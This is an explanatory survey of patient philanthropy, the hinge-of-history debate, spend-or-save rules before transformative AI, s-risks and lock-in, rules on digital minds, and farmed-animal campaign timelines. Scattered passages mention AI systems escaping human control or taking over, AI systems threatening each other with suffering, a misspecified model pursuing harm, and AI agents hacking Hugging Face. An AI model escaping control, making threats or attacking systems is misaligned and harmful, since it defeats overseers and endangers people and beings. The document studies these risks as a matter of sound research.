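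Patience matters most to a donor who starts with a tiny share of the money. A law that forced that donor to pay out on an impatient timetable would eliminate almost all the good the fund could have done. Trammell has suggested waiting about fifty years when the only other donor to the same narrow cause is impatient and equally wealthy. A donor who wants to raise living standards for humanity in general would have to wait until the fund held a large share of the world's wealth, which might take a thousand years. Trammell accepts that such a fund would probably never get that far, but thinks the small chance of success could still make it the best plan.

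In a March 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours and Trammell discussed whether patient donors should make an exception and spend on the COVID-19 pandemic. Trammell's approach implied that they should not, because governments and impatient donors were already keen to spend on it. A patient donor should wait to become rich enough to prepare properly for similar crises, or for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects.

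The case for saving depends on the fund surviving wars, taxes and trustees who lose interest in the founder's aims. Its returns also have to outpace the rise in the cost of doing good, which goes up as poor people become richer and each dollar makes less difference to them. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that poor people who receive cash today could put it in an index fund themselves. If they would rather spend it on mending a roof, a donor who invests the money for their great-grandchildren is overruling them, and needs a reason to think the great-grandchildren will need it more.

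The condition about cost is very hard to check for existential risk. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a recent restatement of the argument, concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing such risks changes over time. Philosophers have therefore asked the broader question of whether the present is an unusually good time to influence the future.

### Influential times

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by the expected good someone could do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. He counts recruiting other altruists as a form of investment. The measure depends on what people know as well as what they could do. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of history, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but had little influence in this sense. If a donor today has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right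 project and a successor would have an 80 per cent chance, passing the money on raises the expected good by a fifth of what the right project would achieve.

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill describes two views on which Parfit would be right. One is the astronomer Carl Sagan's view that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which people have the means to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control them, and that they will be much safer if they survive it. The other, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a lock-in of values is approaching. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field, would either let whoever controlled it decide what happens from then on or decide that itself. On either view, today's donors are influential only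 if they can do something about the danger.

MacAskill thinks both views are probably wrong, or at least that we are probably not among the most influential people who will ever live. He begins with base rates. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, a trillion trillion people may be born. Someone who knew nothing else would have a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people are born, the chance is one in 100 million.

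Raising a claim's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires evidence about ten million times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill says that a good randomised trial with a statistically significant result may provide a factor of about three, and he doesn't see why informal arguments about AI should count for much more. He also finds the conclusion itself suspicious. People who find themselves at the centre of history should suspect their reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the other states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

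MacAskill's other argument is inductive. He asks what we would have wanted a rich, educated European to do with spare money in 1600. That person probably believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, and knew nothing of most of the dangers to humanity. We would rather they had saved the money for us. The same is true, less clearly, of a donor in 1970, before anyone had worked out the theory of nuclear winter. If knowledge and morals keep improving, people in 2200 will wish that we had saved our money for them.

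MacAskill does accept that the present is unusual. Everyone lives on one planet, where a single disaster could reach them all, and the economy is growing at a rate it can't sustain. If it grew at even 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. The period of rapid growth must therefore be brief, and people may discover the decisive technologies during it. MacAskill regards this as the best argument against his view, but it applies about as well to the next few centuries as to the next few decades, and a donor can save money to spend in those centuries.

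### Disputes about the starting odds

The argument began as a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, in which MacAskill put the chance that this century is the most influential at 0.1 to 1 per cent, and called those figures very made-up and unstable. In the comments, Ord objected to the assumption that every century starts with the same chance. He argued that the chance should fall over time, because extinction and lock-in can each happen only once, and if either happens early, no later century can be the decisive one.

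Ord illustrated the point with a rule from the mathematician Laplace. If an event has not happened in n periods and its hazard rate is unknown, the chance that it happens in the next period is roughly 1/n. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which suggests a chance of 1 in 2,000 for this century. But about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so counting human lives instead of years gives a chance of about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent on a slightly different assumption. Fairly ordinary evidence could then raise it above 10 per cent.

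MacAskill replied that by the same rule the first human being should have been 50 per cent confident of being the strongest who would ever live, even while expecting billions of descendants. The result also changes greatly if the count starts with the industrial revolution or with the first mammals. Ord answered that he would apply the rule only where an early event prevents later ones, which isn't true of strength. He objected that MacAskill's method makes extinction or lock-in in the next century look almost impossible before anyone has examined the evidence. Neither has a starting figure that the other must accept, so a donor shouldn't rely heavily on 5 per cent or on one in a million trillion.

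Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a more basic problem. MacAskill's claim that we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people can be true only if humanity survives to produce them. But Parfit called our time the hinge of history because humanity might not survive. To include that possibility, we have to calculate the chance that we are among the most influential people in each possible future and then average those chances, rather than divide one by the average number of people across those futures.

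The difference can be enormous. Let N be the number of centuries humanity has left, counting this one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that N is 1 and a 90 per cent chance that it is a million. Then

1 / E(N) ≈ 1 / 900,000

E(1 / N) ≈ 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.1

where E means the expected value. If this century is the last, it is certainly the most influential one remaining, and that possibility alone provides nearly all of the 10 per cent. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Mogensen's paper, used the second method with his own forecasts and put the chance for this century below 0.987 per cent. With MacAskill's formulation, he got less than one in a million trillion.

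This correction matters to donors because money saved for 2200 is worthless if nobody is alive then. It also means that the base rate can't settle the argument, because the size of the correction depends mostly on how likely humanity is to end soon, which was the original point of disagreement.

Mogensen also doubts the inductive argument, because it ignores how the value of investing has changed. Perhaps direct spending does far more good now than in 1600, but investing may have improved just as much. If the two have always been equally good, their rise gives no reason to prefer saving today. It is also unclear what counts as investing and what counts as spending. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but apparently counts shaping the values of a religion as spending, though it might do good for just as long. These objections don't undermine MacAskill's point about ignorance,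 which applies Ord's idea of nearsightedness to money. A donor has to weigh that point against the chance of being too late.

### High risk and the value of reducing it

People who expect a catastrophe often assume that a higher risk makes preventing it more valuable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that this can be wrong. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

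V = v(1 − r) / r

With a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one. With a risk of 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

Suppose donors can cut this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk is 20 per cent, they raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by two percentage points. If it is 2 per cent, they raise that chance by only 0.2 points, but humanity can then expect to last ten times as long. The two differences cancel, so the work is worth a tenth of v in both cases. If donors could instead remove the same number of percentage points in either case, their work would be worth ten times as much when the risk is 2 per cent.

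High risk makes prevention very valuable only if the risk soon falls. The table gives Thorstad's results for the value of cutting this century's risk by one tenth, assuming a risk of 20 per cent per century during the dangerous period. The unit is the value of one century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
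| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so quickly. He finds Sagan's hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support a fall of this size. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but he cites Ord's estimates of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together this century and one in six for the total risk. He gives more weight to Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies will pay more for safety. But Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction fear new technology, and it assumes that countries will buy the right amount of safety even though each would prefer the others to pay.

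Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI might end the dangerous period by putting a single body in charge of managing risks. Anyone who expects such a transformation can still believe in a short time of perils, but they have to believe that the danger is great now and that the world will be extremely safe afterwards.

Even a very high risk of extinction is a weak reason to spend quickly if it is spread evenly over time. A 20 per cent risk over a century is about 0.22 per cent a year, which lowers a 5 per cent return only slightly. Spending quickly makes sense only if the risk is concentrated in the next few years or decades, as it may be with AI.

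### The spend-or-save rule

Suppose a donor's money will be useless once a transformation has happened. If the money stays invested for a year, it grows by the rate of return, but the transformation may come first. Saving for a year therefore multiplies the expected value of the money by

(1 + return) × (1 − hazard rate)

With an annual return of 5 per cent and an annual hazard rate of 10 per cent, money saved for a year has 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times the expected value of money spent now. The donor loses 5.5 per cent of the expected value by waiting a year and about 43 per cent by waiting ten. At that return, spending now is better than saving whenever the hazard rate is above about 4.8 per cent.

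Ord's forecast for transformative AI falls close to that line. The hazard rates it implies make the multiplier 1.004 for the first five years and about 0.98 from then until his median date. On these numbers, a donor gains almost nothing by saving until the early 2030s and loses by saving after that. If other donors also take the best opportunities, so that what is left does 5 per cent less good each year, the multiplier is about 0.95 even in the first five years.

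The rule treats every dollar as equally useful, which implies that the donor should spend either everything or nothing. That is reasonable for someone who gives a few thousand dollars to a large field, but a billionaire would soon run out of good projects. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a formula for this case, in which the donor spends part of the fund each year. If each doubling of spending does the same amount of extra good, the donor should spend a share equal to the discount rate, whatever the investments earn. For someone whose only reason to discount is a 10 per cent hazard rate, that means a tenth of the fund every year.

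### If money still matters afterwards

Money might still do some good during or after a transformation, and a donor who owns shares in AI companies might have far more of it. Let R be the number of times the fund multiplies if the transformation comes this year, and u the good that a dollar does afterwards compared with a dollar now. The multiplier becomes

(1 + return) × (1 − hazard rate) + hazard rate × R × u

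With the same return and hazard rate as before, this is 0.945 + 0.1 × R × u, so saving is better if R × u is more than 0.55.

| Growth of the fund if the transformation comes (R) | Saving wins if a dollar afterwards does at least this much of the good it does now (u) |
|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 52% |
| 10 times | 5.5% |
| 100 times | 0.55% |

The average has to include the worlds in which AI has killed everyone or a dictator has confiscated the fund, where u is zero. Still, if the fund would grow a hundredfold, saving would be right even if money became nearly useless. Donors disagree mainly about R and u.

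### What donors heard in 2026

In 2019, MacAskill wrote as if the more influential time to spend money was probably centuries away. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and that people should prepare now because they cannot leave every problem to later AI systems. MacAskill still advises large donors to save, but he now thinks the more influential time may be close enough for today's donors to spend their savings then themselves.

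He makes the case with his colleague Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast on early-stage research. They think returns of 10 to 100 times are plausible for a donor who takes transformative AI seriously, and that markets have not priced it in. They suggest spending most philanthropic money during the rapid progress that follows human-level AI, rather than before it arrives. By then, a charity could hire AI workers instead of spending years recruiting people, and donors who adapt faster than large institutions might find extraordinary bargains.

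They raise several problems with waiting themselves. A donor's values may change while the money grows, which might be a reason to give it irrevocably to an independent foundation. New donors might make the money unnecessary. MacAskill also worries that learning to give well on a large scale may require years of trial and error that AI cannot shorten. Both think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

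Carol N (2026) reports in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that MacAskill, in an unpublished draft, suggests giving away perhaps 5 per cent of a large donor's current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She would give 30 to 50 per cent. Under the simple formula for billionaires, her range corresponds to a discount rate of roughly 10 to 18 per cent a year, and MacAskill's figure to about 1.5 per cent.

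She expects other people's money to grow as well. Many future donors already own shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, so a boom would enrich them all. In her example, a donor's billion dollars is half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until it has grown to ten billion, annual funding will have reached a trillion dollars, and the donor's share will be only 1 per cent. If influence is proportional to that share, R × u is 0.02, so saving is much worse than spending now.

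Her model's figure of $100 billion a year still to arrive, before any boom, is at the high end of current estimates. A July 2026 post that appears alongside the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* cites Nan Ransohoff's suggestion that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in giving. The model also assumes that philanthropy as a whole does the same amount of good in both years. Saving would break even if philanthropy could do about 28 times as much good during the transformation. MacAskill might well accept such a number. Carol N explains in a comment that he thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so steering towards the best of them could matter more than preventing extinction.

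Another commenter quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz expects that by the time donors want to spend their savings, humanity will have died or lost control, or will be succeeding and have plenty of money. In each case u would be close to zero. The commenter adds that some preparations, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions, take years regardless of budget.

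The two sides agree that donors should pay now for things that will help them give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. MacAskill treats this as a separate category of spending. Carol N thinks ordinary grants do much the same, because they start organisations and give donors practice. She works for Manifund, which distributes donors' money and would gain if they took her advice, but there is evidence for her view. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that when AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July, OpenAI turned to Redwood Research, which the grantmaker Coefficient Giving had helped start and still funds. A donor who had saved until July could not have bought an experienced team that month.

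Coefficient's main donors, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, are no longer letting their fortune build up. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that they are approaching a "spend-down rate", at which their giving will eventually use up the money. Coefficient also directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025.

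## Preventing vast suffering before power and values are fixed

MacAskill's advice to save money assumes that donors will still be able to influence the future while AI is transforming it. People who work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any in history so far, fear that this chance may end, perhaps quite soon. If whoever holds power when it ends could cause or allow such suffering, a few years of work beforehand might matter more than any amount of work afterwards.

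S-risks differ from familiar horrors in scale. Tobias Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, reserves the term for suffering several orders of magnitude above today's total, which excludes factory farming. Such a future need not be bad for everyone. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, includes futures in which many fortunate lives exist alongside vast numbers of horrible ones.

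### How such suffering could come about

Baumann sorts s-risks by their cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of people or machines pursuing other goals. Animals learn partly through pain, so AI systems might also learn faster from an equivalent. Companies might run enormous numbers of these systems and, if the systems could suffer, cause vast suffering without intending to. Scientists might also simulate whole populations of sentient minds to predict their behavior.

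Deliberate s-risks come from sadism, hatred or revenge, or from threats that one side carries out during a war. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. For example, wild animals might be starving or dying of disease on many planets. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since there is no sign of life elsewhere and no obvious reason to expect a vast new natural source of suffering.

In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni describes how well-intentioned developers could create an AI system that deliberately causes suffering. Most goals an AI system might have do not concern suffering. But if developers train a system to care about suffering and make a small mistake, they could produce one that aims to increase it, which DiGiovanni calls a near miss. In a harmless case at OpenAI, a bug made a language model maximize its output of the text that people rated worst,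 which its developers had been training it to avoid. AI systems with different goals might also threaten each other with suffering, even though none of them has suffering as a goal, and carry out the threats when bargaining fails.

Baumann calls his examples informed guesses. He thinks the scenarios people can name today may be only a small part of the danger, just as medieval scholars could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb.

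### The argument for acting first

A transformation of humanity could settle who holds power and what they value. Suffering under those rulers could be vast and last for an extremely long time, and once they were secure, nobody else would have much influence over it. Work done before then should therefore prevent more suffering than the same work done later, provided people can tell which actions would reduce the suffering and which would add to it.

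Ordinary suffering gives less reason to hurry. DiGiovanni thinks that if s-risks are avoided, later generations will probably be willing and able to end familiar causes of misery such as poverty and congenital disease. On that view, Pearce's plan to abolish suffering can wait because people will still be able to carry it out in a century, whereas they may not be able to remove a regime that has made itself permanent.

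### How power and values could become fixed

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the world as locked in once the range of its possible long-run outcomes has become much smaller. Extinction is a lock-in by this definition, and so is the rule of a dictator who could change his mind but almost certainly never will.

Their main claim concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Rulers who have AGI and want to preserve a constitution could train a system to enforce it, put that system in charge of the police and the army, and keep copies in many places, with error correction to prevent data decay. The aims of the working copies might drift as they learned from experience, so when a hard case arose, officials could start up an untouched original and ask it what the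 constitution requires. They could also consult many copies with slightly different histories and take a majority vote, which would cancel out random drift.

MacAskill describes other ways that power and values could become fixed in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Rulers who stopped ageing, or who copied their minds into computers, would never have to hand over to successors with different ideas. Rulers who could design the next generation of children or AI systems could make citizens who approved of them, and would then have little need for secret police. Some people might alter their own minds so that no evidence could weaken their religious belief or party loyalty.

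The events that used to upset regimes might stop happening. New inventions would become rare once people had discovered nearly everything, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies. Even without a world power, the groups that first settle star systems could keep them for good if those systems are much easier to defend than to attack.

A government could secure lasting power in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold on for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure another 40, a process he calls lock-in escape velocity. Lengthening the terms matters more than making each one safer. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each term. Its chance of surviving twenty terms is 12 per cent, however long the terms are. Twenty terms of 10 years last 200 years, but if the first lasts 10 years and each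 later term is twice as long as the one before, they last more than ten million years.

### Reasons to doubt it

Past attempts to rule for ever have failed. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except the sun disc Aten, but after his death Egyptians gradually returned to the old gods and demolished many of his monuments. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that death and foreign armies ended these projects, and that a world with AGI might face neither problem.

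But death may matter less than this reply suggests. The same paper mentions an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging, so immortality would help a ruler little unless something else also prevented coups, revolts and lost wars.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lasting stability would be feasible, which is a weaker claim than saying it is likely. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. But they are more confident about storing values than about keeping AI systems faithful to them, and they concede that they cannot rule out every source of drift. Perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution they could not change later.

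MacAskill expects people to try to lock in their power. Those who hold power usually want to keep it, and they may think it reckless to give it up if they fear that fascists or communists will take over next. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of the fall will come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction.

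If MacAskill is right, about two-thirds of the variance will remain in 2100, so his figure does not support the claim that influence largely ends with the transformation. But the figure is an average, and it could reflect a one in three chance that everything becomes fixed and a two in three chance that nothing does. If that one in three risk is spread evenly over the rest of the century, the annual risk is about 0.5 per cent, and a ten-year delay would lose about 5 per cent of the value of preventing a bad lock-in. If the whole risk falls within the next twenty years, because AGI arrives then, the annual risk is about 2 per cent, and the same delay would lose nearly a fifth of the value.

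Finnveden and colleagues also point out that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will enter one eventually. Some kind of lock-in may therefore be inevitable, but its date and form are not. People who want to prevent s-risks hope to influence its form, and how urgent their work is depends on when lock-in happens.

### How much weight the far future deserves

Even an unlikely lock-in could dominate the sums if enough beings had to live under it. Brian Tomasik, who helped to create the Foundational Research Institute, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, sets out the calculation on his website Reducing Suffering. He compares a charity that helps about a billion animals in the near future with one that does nothing for them but is 1 per cent better at improving the far future. Suppose that the far future contains the equivalent of 10³⁸ people for 10¹⁰ years.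 Suppose also that we multiply any effect on it by some small number, to allow for everything that might stop the effort from working. The far-future charity does more good if that number is greater than

10⁹ / (0.01 × 10³⁸ × 10¹⁰) = 10⁻³⁷

Tomasik trusts this result less than the arithmetic seems to warrant. His conclusions from calculations about tiny chances of enormous payoffs have reversed repeatedly as he thought of new considerations. The prior probability that anyone alive today can affect astronomical numbers of others may also fall as fast as those numbers grow, much as in MacAskill's argument about the hinge of history.

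Near-term charities affect the far future too, for instance by making concern for animals more normal. Tomasik concludes that a far-future charity cannot be millions of times better than a near-term one, and probably not even thousands of times. He also expects other researchers to take up many subjects that look neglected today. But he thinks people's usual indifference to the distant future has left some very good opportunities unused, and that most of us are too satisfied with small but certain achievements.

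On balance, he finds the case for far-future work somewhat stronger. He still feels a need to give at least about 40 per cent of his resources to short-term work, such as reducing pain in slaughterhouses, because he cannot bear to ignore animals and people in agony now. He describes this as a second set of values and does not claim that the calculation supports it.

Baumann agrees with most of Tomasik's points, but his rough estimates are far less extreme. He estimates that the period more than a thousand years from now accounts for 92 per cent of expected suffering, and for about 90 per cent of the difference a typical altruistic project makes, after adjusting for how hard and how neglected the work is. On these numbers, the far future matters about nine times as much as the near future, a gap that an unusually good near-term relief project could easily close. Baumann notes that near-term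 suffering may also be hard to reduce, because wild animals and insects may experience much of it, and nobody can reliably predict how an intervention will affect them.

A large future is not by itself a reason to hurry. In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, Baumann (2021) is unsure that campaigns asking people to care about more kinds of beings are especially urgent, because their urgency depends on whether a lock-in or some other decisive event is coming soon.

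### Getting the direction right

Someone who tries to influence events a thousand years away may easily make them worse. Suppose that an action will change future suffering by 100 units in one direction or the other. If the chance that it reduces suffering is 51 per cent, the expected reduction is

0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2

At 60 per cent, the action reduces suffering by 20 units on average, and at 49 per cent it adds 2. Learning enough to move from 51 to 60 per cent therefore increases the expected reduction by 18 units, as much as carrying out the original action another nine times.

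DiGiovanni shows that it is hard to be confident even about popular proposals. Teaching AI systems to do what their designers intend might prevent a takeover by an AI that could run huge numbers of suffering minds for its own purposes. But the same methods could give a cruel dictator an obedient tool, or turn a complete failure of training into a near miss, which could be worse. People who learn to care about digital minds might create more of them, and some might be miserable. Settling space would let humanity help any animals suffering on other planets, but it would also provide the resources for an s-risk.

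DiGiovanni has more confidence in research on how AI systems with different goals can reach agreements without threats. One proposal is to give a system a surrogate goal, a harmless goal in addition to its real ones. The aim is for blackmailers to threaten the surrogate goal instead, so that nobody suffers if they carry out the threat.

Work to reduce existential risk can also point the wrong way. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines that terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons, and that a strong world government would lower the chance of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. That government would also be more authoritarian for ever, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable. The paper separates the value of any action into the part that comes from changing the chance of a catastrophe and the part that comes from changing the future if there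 is no catastrophe. If a future without the world government is worth 100, the two parts are

0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4

so the world government does more harm than good, although it removes the risk of extinction.

Knutsson relies on the ethics of imposing risks on others rather than on expected value. He thinks it is right to drive slightly too fast to get an injured person to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians in some danger, but wrong to put them in the same danger only to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Similarly, he does not think we may expose future beings to extreme suffering just so that others can enjoy wonderful lives. He would generally allow measures against extinction only if they reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of vast suffering. This rule is difficult to apply because almost anything that helps humanity survive also keeps a terrible future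 possible.

### Capacity and risk factors

Baumann recommends capacity building because nobody can be sure which direct measures will help. This means putting people who want to reduce suffering in a better position to do so later. They can study the subject, form a stable community, and get to know the people whose cooperation they will need. He warns against recruiting as many supporters as possible at the expense of these tasks. Capacity building is close to what Ord called growth and self-improvement, and both are of no use if power and values become fixed before the movement is ready.

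People can also work on risk factors, which are conditions that make many different disasters more likely or more severe. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* takes the concept from ordinary disaster prevention, where bad government can prevent an effective response to a disaster even if it didn't cause it. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, lists factors such as vengeful or sadistic leaders, escalating conflicts, indifference to non-human beings, and incentives to ignore harm. He hopes that reducing these factors will protect against many disasters, much as a doctor can recommend exercise without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. He expects the factors to make each other worse, so he would keep all of them fairly low rather than try to eliminate one.

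This advice is much easier to trust than a plan that depends on a particular scenario, because it is hard to think of a future in which more sadistic leaders would reduce suffering. But many people already oppose war and political polarisation for other reasons, so a few more will make less difference than in a neglected field. Ajantaival also warns against acting too soon, since increasing an s-risk could be the worst thing a person ever does.

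The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* applies the same caution to AI. Its argument for concentrating on AI now is the danger of a lock-in, either by people who use AI to entrench themselves or by AI systems that escape human control. Its counterarguments are that present methods may not lead to superintelligence, that a small group of altruists may not be able to affect an industry under such strong commercial and military pressure, and that perhaps nobody knows what to ask for. It concludes that suffering-reducers should take AI seriously without neglecting everything else. It favours building a field of AI governance concerned with suffering and researching neglected subjects such as artificial suffering, while remaining ready to act more directly.

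The doubt about present methods is much weaker now that AI systems have improved. The uncertainty about what to ask for remains, and it is the better reason for the Center's moderate position. But if transformative AI may well arrive within five years, a group that spends all five on research and recruitment risks missing its chance. It needs at least a few proposals it is prepared to support now.

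### Leaving the choice to later people

Waiting leaves the decision to someone else. The researcher Jaime Sevilla modelled this using "vantage points", future moments to which people today can delegate a decision. Waiting is more attractive if people at the vantage point will know more, and less attractive if they may no longer share our values. Their greater power to shape outcomes can make waiting either more or less attractive.

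A much simpler calculation than Sevilla's shows why. Let v be how much better some outcome is than the alternative, w the chance that later decision-makers will want it, and c the chance that they can achieve it if they do. Leaving the choice open is then worth w × c × v, while ruling the outcome out today is worth zero. Suppose w is 0.5 and technology will raise c from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Value of the outcome (v) | Leaving it open, if later people are weak (c = 0.2) | Leaving it open, if they are powerful (c = 0.8) |
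|---|---|---|
| +100 | +10 | +40 |
| −100 | −10 | −40 |

If later people will be better able to achieve a good outcome, we should wait before doing anything irreversible. But if they will be better able to bring about a bad one, we should commit to the alternative now, contrary to the usual advice to keep options open. Sevilla warned that the model omits reversible decisions and any improvement in how well people reason, and did not think its conclusions gave much practical guidance.

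Whether decisions about reducing suffering can wait depends on our successors' values as well as their knowledge. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a paper on handing decisions to AI systems, observes that people sensibly trust financial advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's skill outweighs the difference in interests. Later generations may likewise have somewhat different values and far better knowledge, in which case most decisions about reducing suffering could safely wait for them. But if the successor may be a sadistic dictator, better knowledge would make things worse, and it is important to set limits on his power before he takes office.

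### A rule against artificial minds that can suffer

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide ban, lasting until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. A narrower rule would ban companies from building artificial minds that can suffer. We can use this rule to compare acting before an industry exists with acting once it does.

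Suppose companies begin running a new kind of AI system in year 10, starting with a million copies. The number doubles every year until it reaches about a billion in year 20, and then stays there. In year 30 a lock-in fixes the law as it stands for the next thousand years. There is a 10 per cent chance that the systems suffer. If they do, a rule adopted in year 5 would prevent about 1,011 billion years of suffering, counting each copy separately, and one adopted in year 20 would prevent about 1,010 billion.

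The fifteen-year delay therefore loses only a thousandth of the benefit if the rule is still as easy to adopt, but it will probably be harder. In year 5 a legislature can forbid something that nobody yet sells. By year 20 a ban would hurt investors, employees and customers, many of whom will sincerely believe that the systems feel nothing. Parliament had to compensate slave owners to end slavery in the British colonies. Suppose the chance of adopting the rule falls from 20 per cent in year 5 to 2 per cent in year 20.

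Waiting also lets people learn more, which is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma. An early rule might forbid the wrong designs, because nobody yet knows which features would make a machine suffer. Suppose an early rule covers the right designs half the time, and a late one does so 90% of the time.

| Rule attempted in | Chance of adoption | Chance that it covers the right designs | Expected years of suffering prevented |
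|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 20% | 50% | 10.1 billion |
| Year 20 | 2% | 90% | 1.8 billion |
| After year 30 | 0% | – | 0 |

On these numbers, the early attempt is worth more than five times as much as the late one. The late attempt would be better only if its chance of success were above 11 per cent. Campaigners could try in both years, unless a badly designed first rule persuaded legislators that they had already dealt with the problem.

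DiGiovanni observes that if companies can easily build minds that don't suffer, they will probably do so by default. If it is difficult, some won't make the effort unless a law requires it, and the harder it is, the more they will resist such a law. An early law would give them a reason to develop painless designs before they had invested in others. It would also avoid one way concern for digital minds can backfire, because it would aim for fewer minds that might suffer rather than more minds of every kind.

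An early rule might itself become locked in, along with its mistakes. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore suggests that major laws on digital rights should lapse unless legislators renew them. A rule adopted in year 5 could come up for renewal in year 15, when people would know more about which systems can suffer. But by then 32 million copies would be in use under whatever exceptions the companies had found, and the renewal would give the companies their first good opportunity to end the rule.

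The paper lists the first legal framework for digital beings among the decisions whose effects could last indefinitely. Some legislators have already begun to write one, mainly to keep AI from acquiring rights. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also have declared AI systems non-sentient.

Companies have taken a few voluntary steps in the other direction. In 2025 Anthropic, which is unsure whether its Claude models have any welfare to protect, gave some of them the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. It also promised to keep, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had publicly released. Neither measure restricts what kind of mind anyone may build.

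The Idaho and Utah laws would not stop a legislature from adopting such a restriction, since many countries punish cruelty to animals without treating them as legal persons. A law like the one proposed in Ohio would be a greater obstacle, because its supporters could say the state had already decided there was nobody to protect.

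## Farmed animals in the years before advanced AI

Few people doubt that hens and pigs can suffer. More than 23 billion animals live on factory farms, according to *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence* (2025), a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Lewis Bollard, who directs grants for farmed animals at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Dwarkesh Patel began by asking whether Bollard was only trying to make conditions more tolerable for ten years until AI solved the problem. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, an essay about the exchange, reports Bollard's answer that farmers might use better technology to farm even more intensively, and that even excellent meat substitutes would face cultural and political barriers.

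People who work on AI tend to share Patel's assumption, while those who work on animals tend to share Bollard's doubts. The disagreement affects what advocates should do this year, because some of their projects help animals within months and others take decades.

### How soon help reaches the animals

The Shrimp Welfare Project supplies producers with stunners so that shrimp die more humanely. A stunner is usually working six to eight months after a producer signs an agreement. Vasco Grilo, who doubted that progress has lasting effects, added a year for reaching the agreement and estimated about 19 months from donation to benefit.

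Many campaigns that press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens take three to five years to make a difference, according to *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris, 2025). Laws can take even longer, and courts can overturn them. In November 2026 a judge struck down Arizona's cage-free egg rule, rejecting the state agriculture department's argument that it had broad authority to regulate (Fischer, 2026, *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule*).

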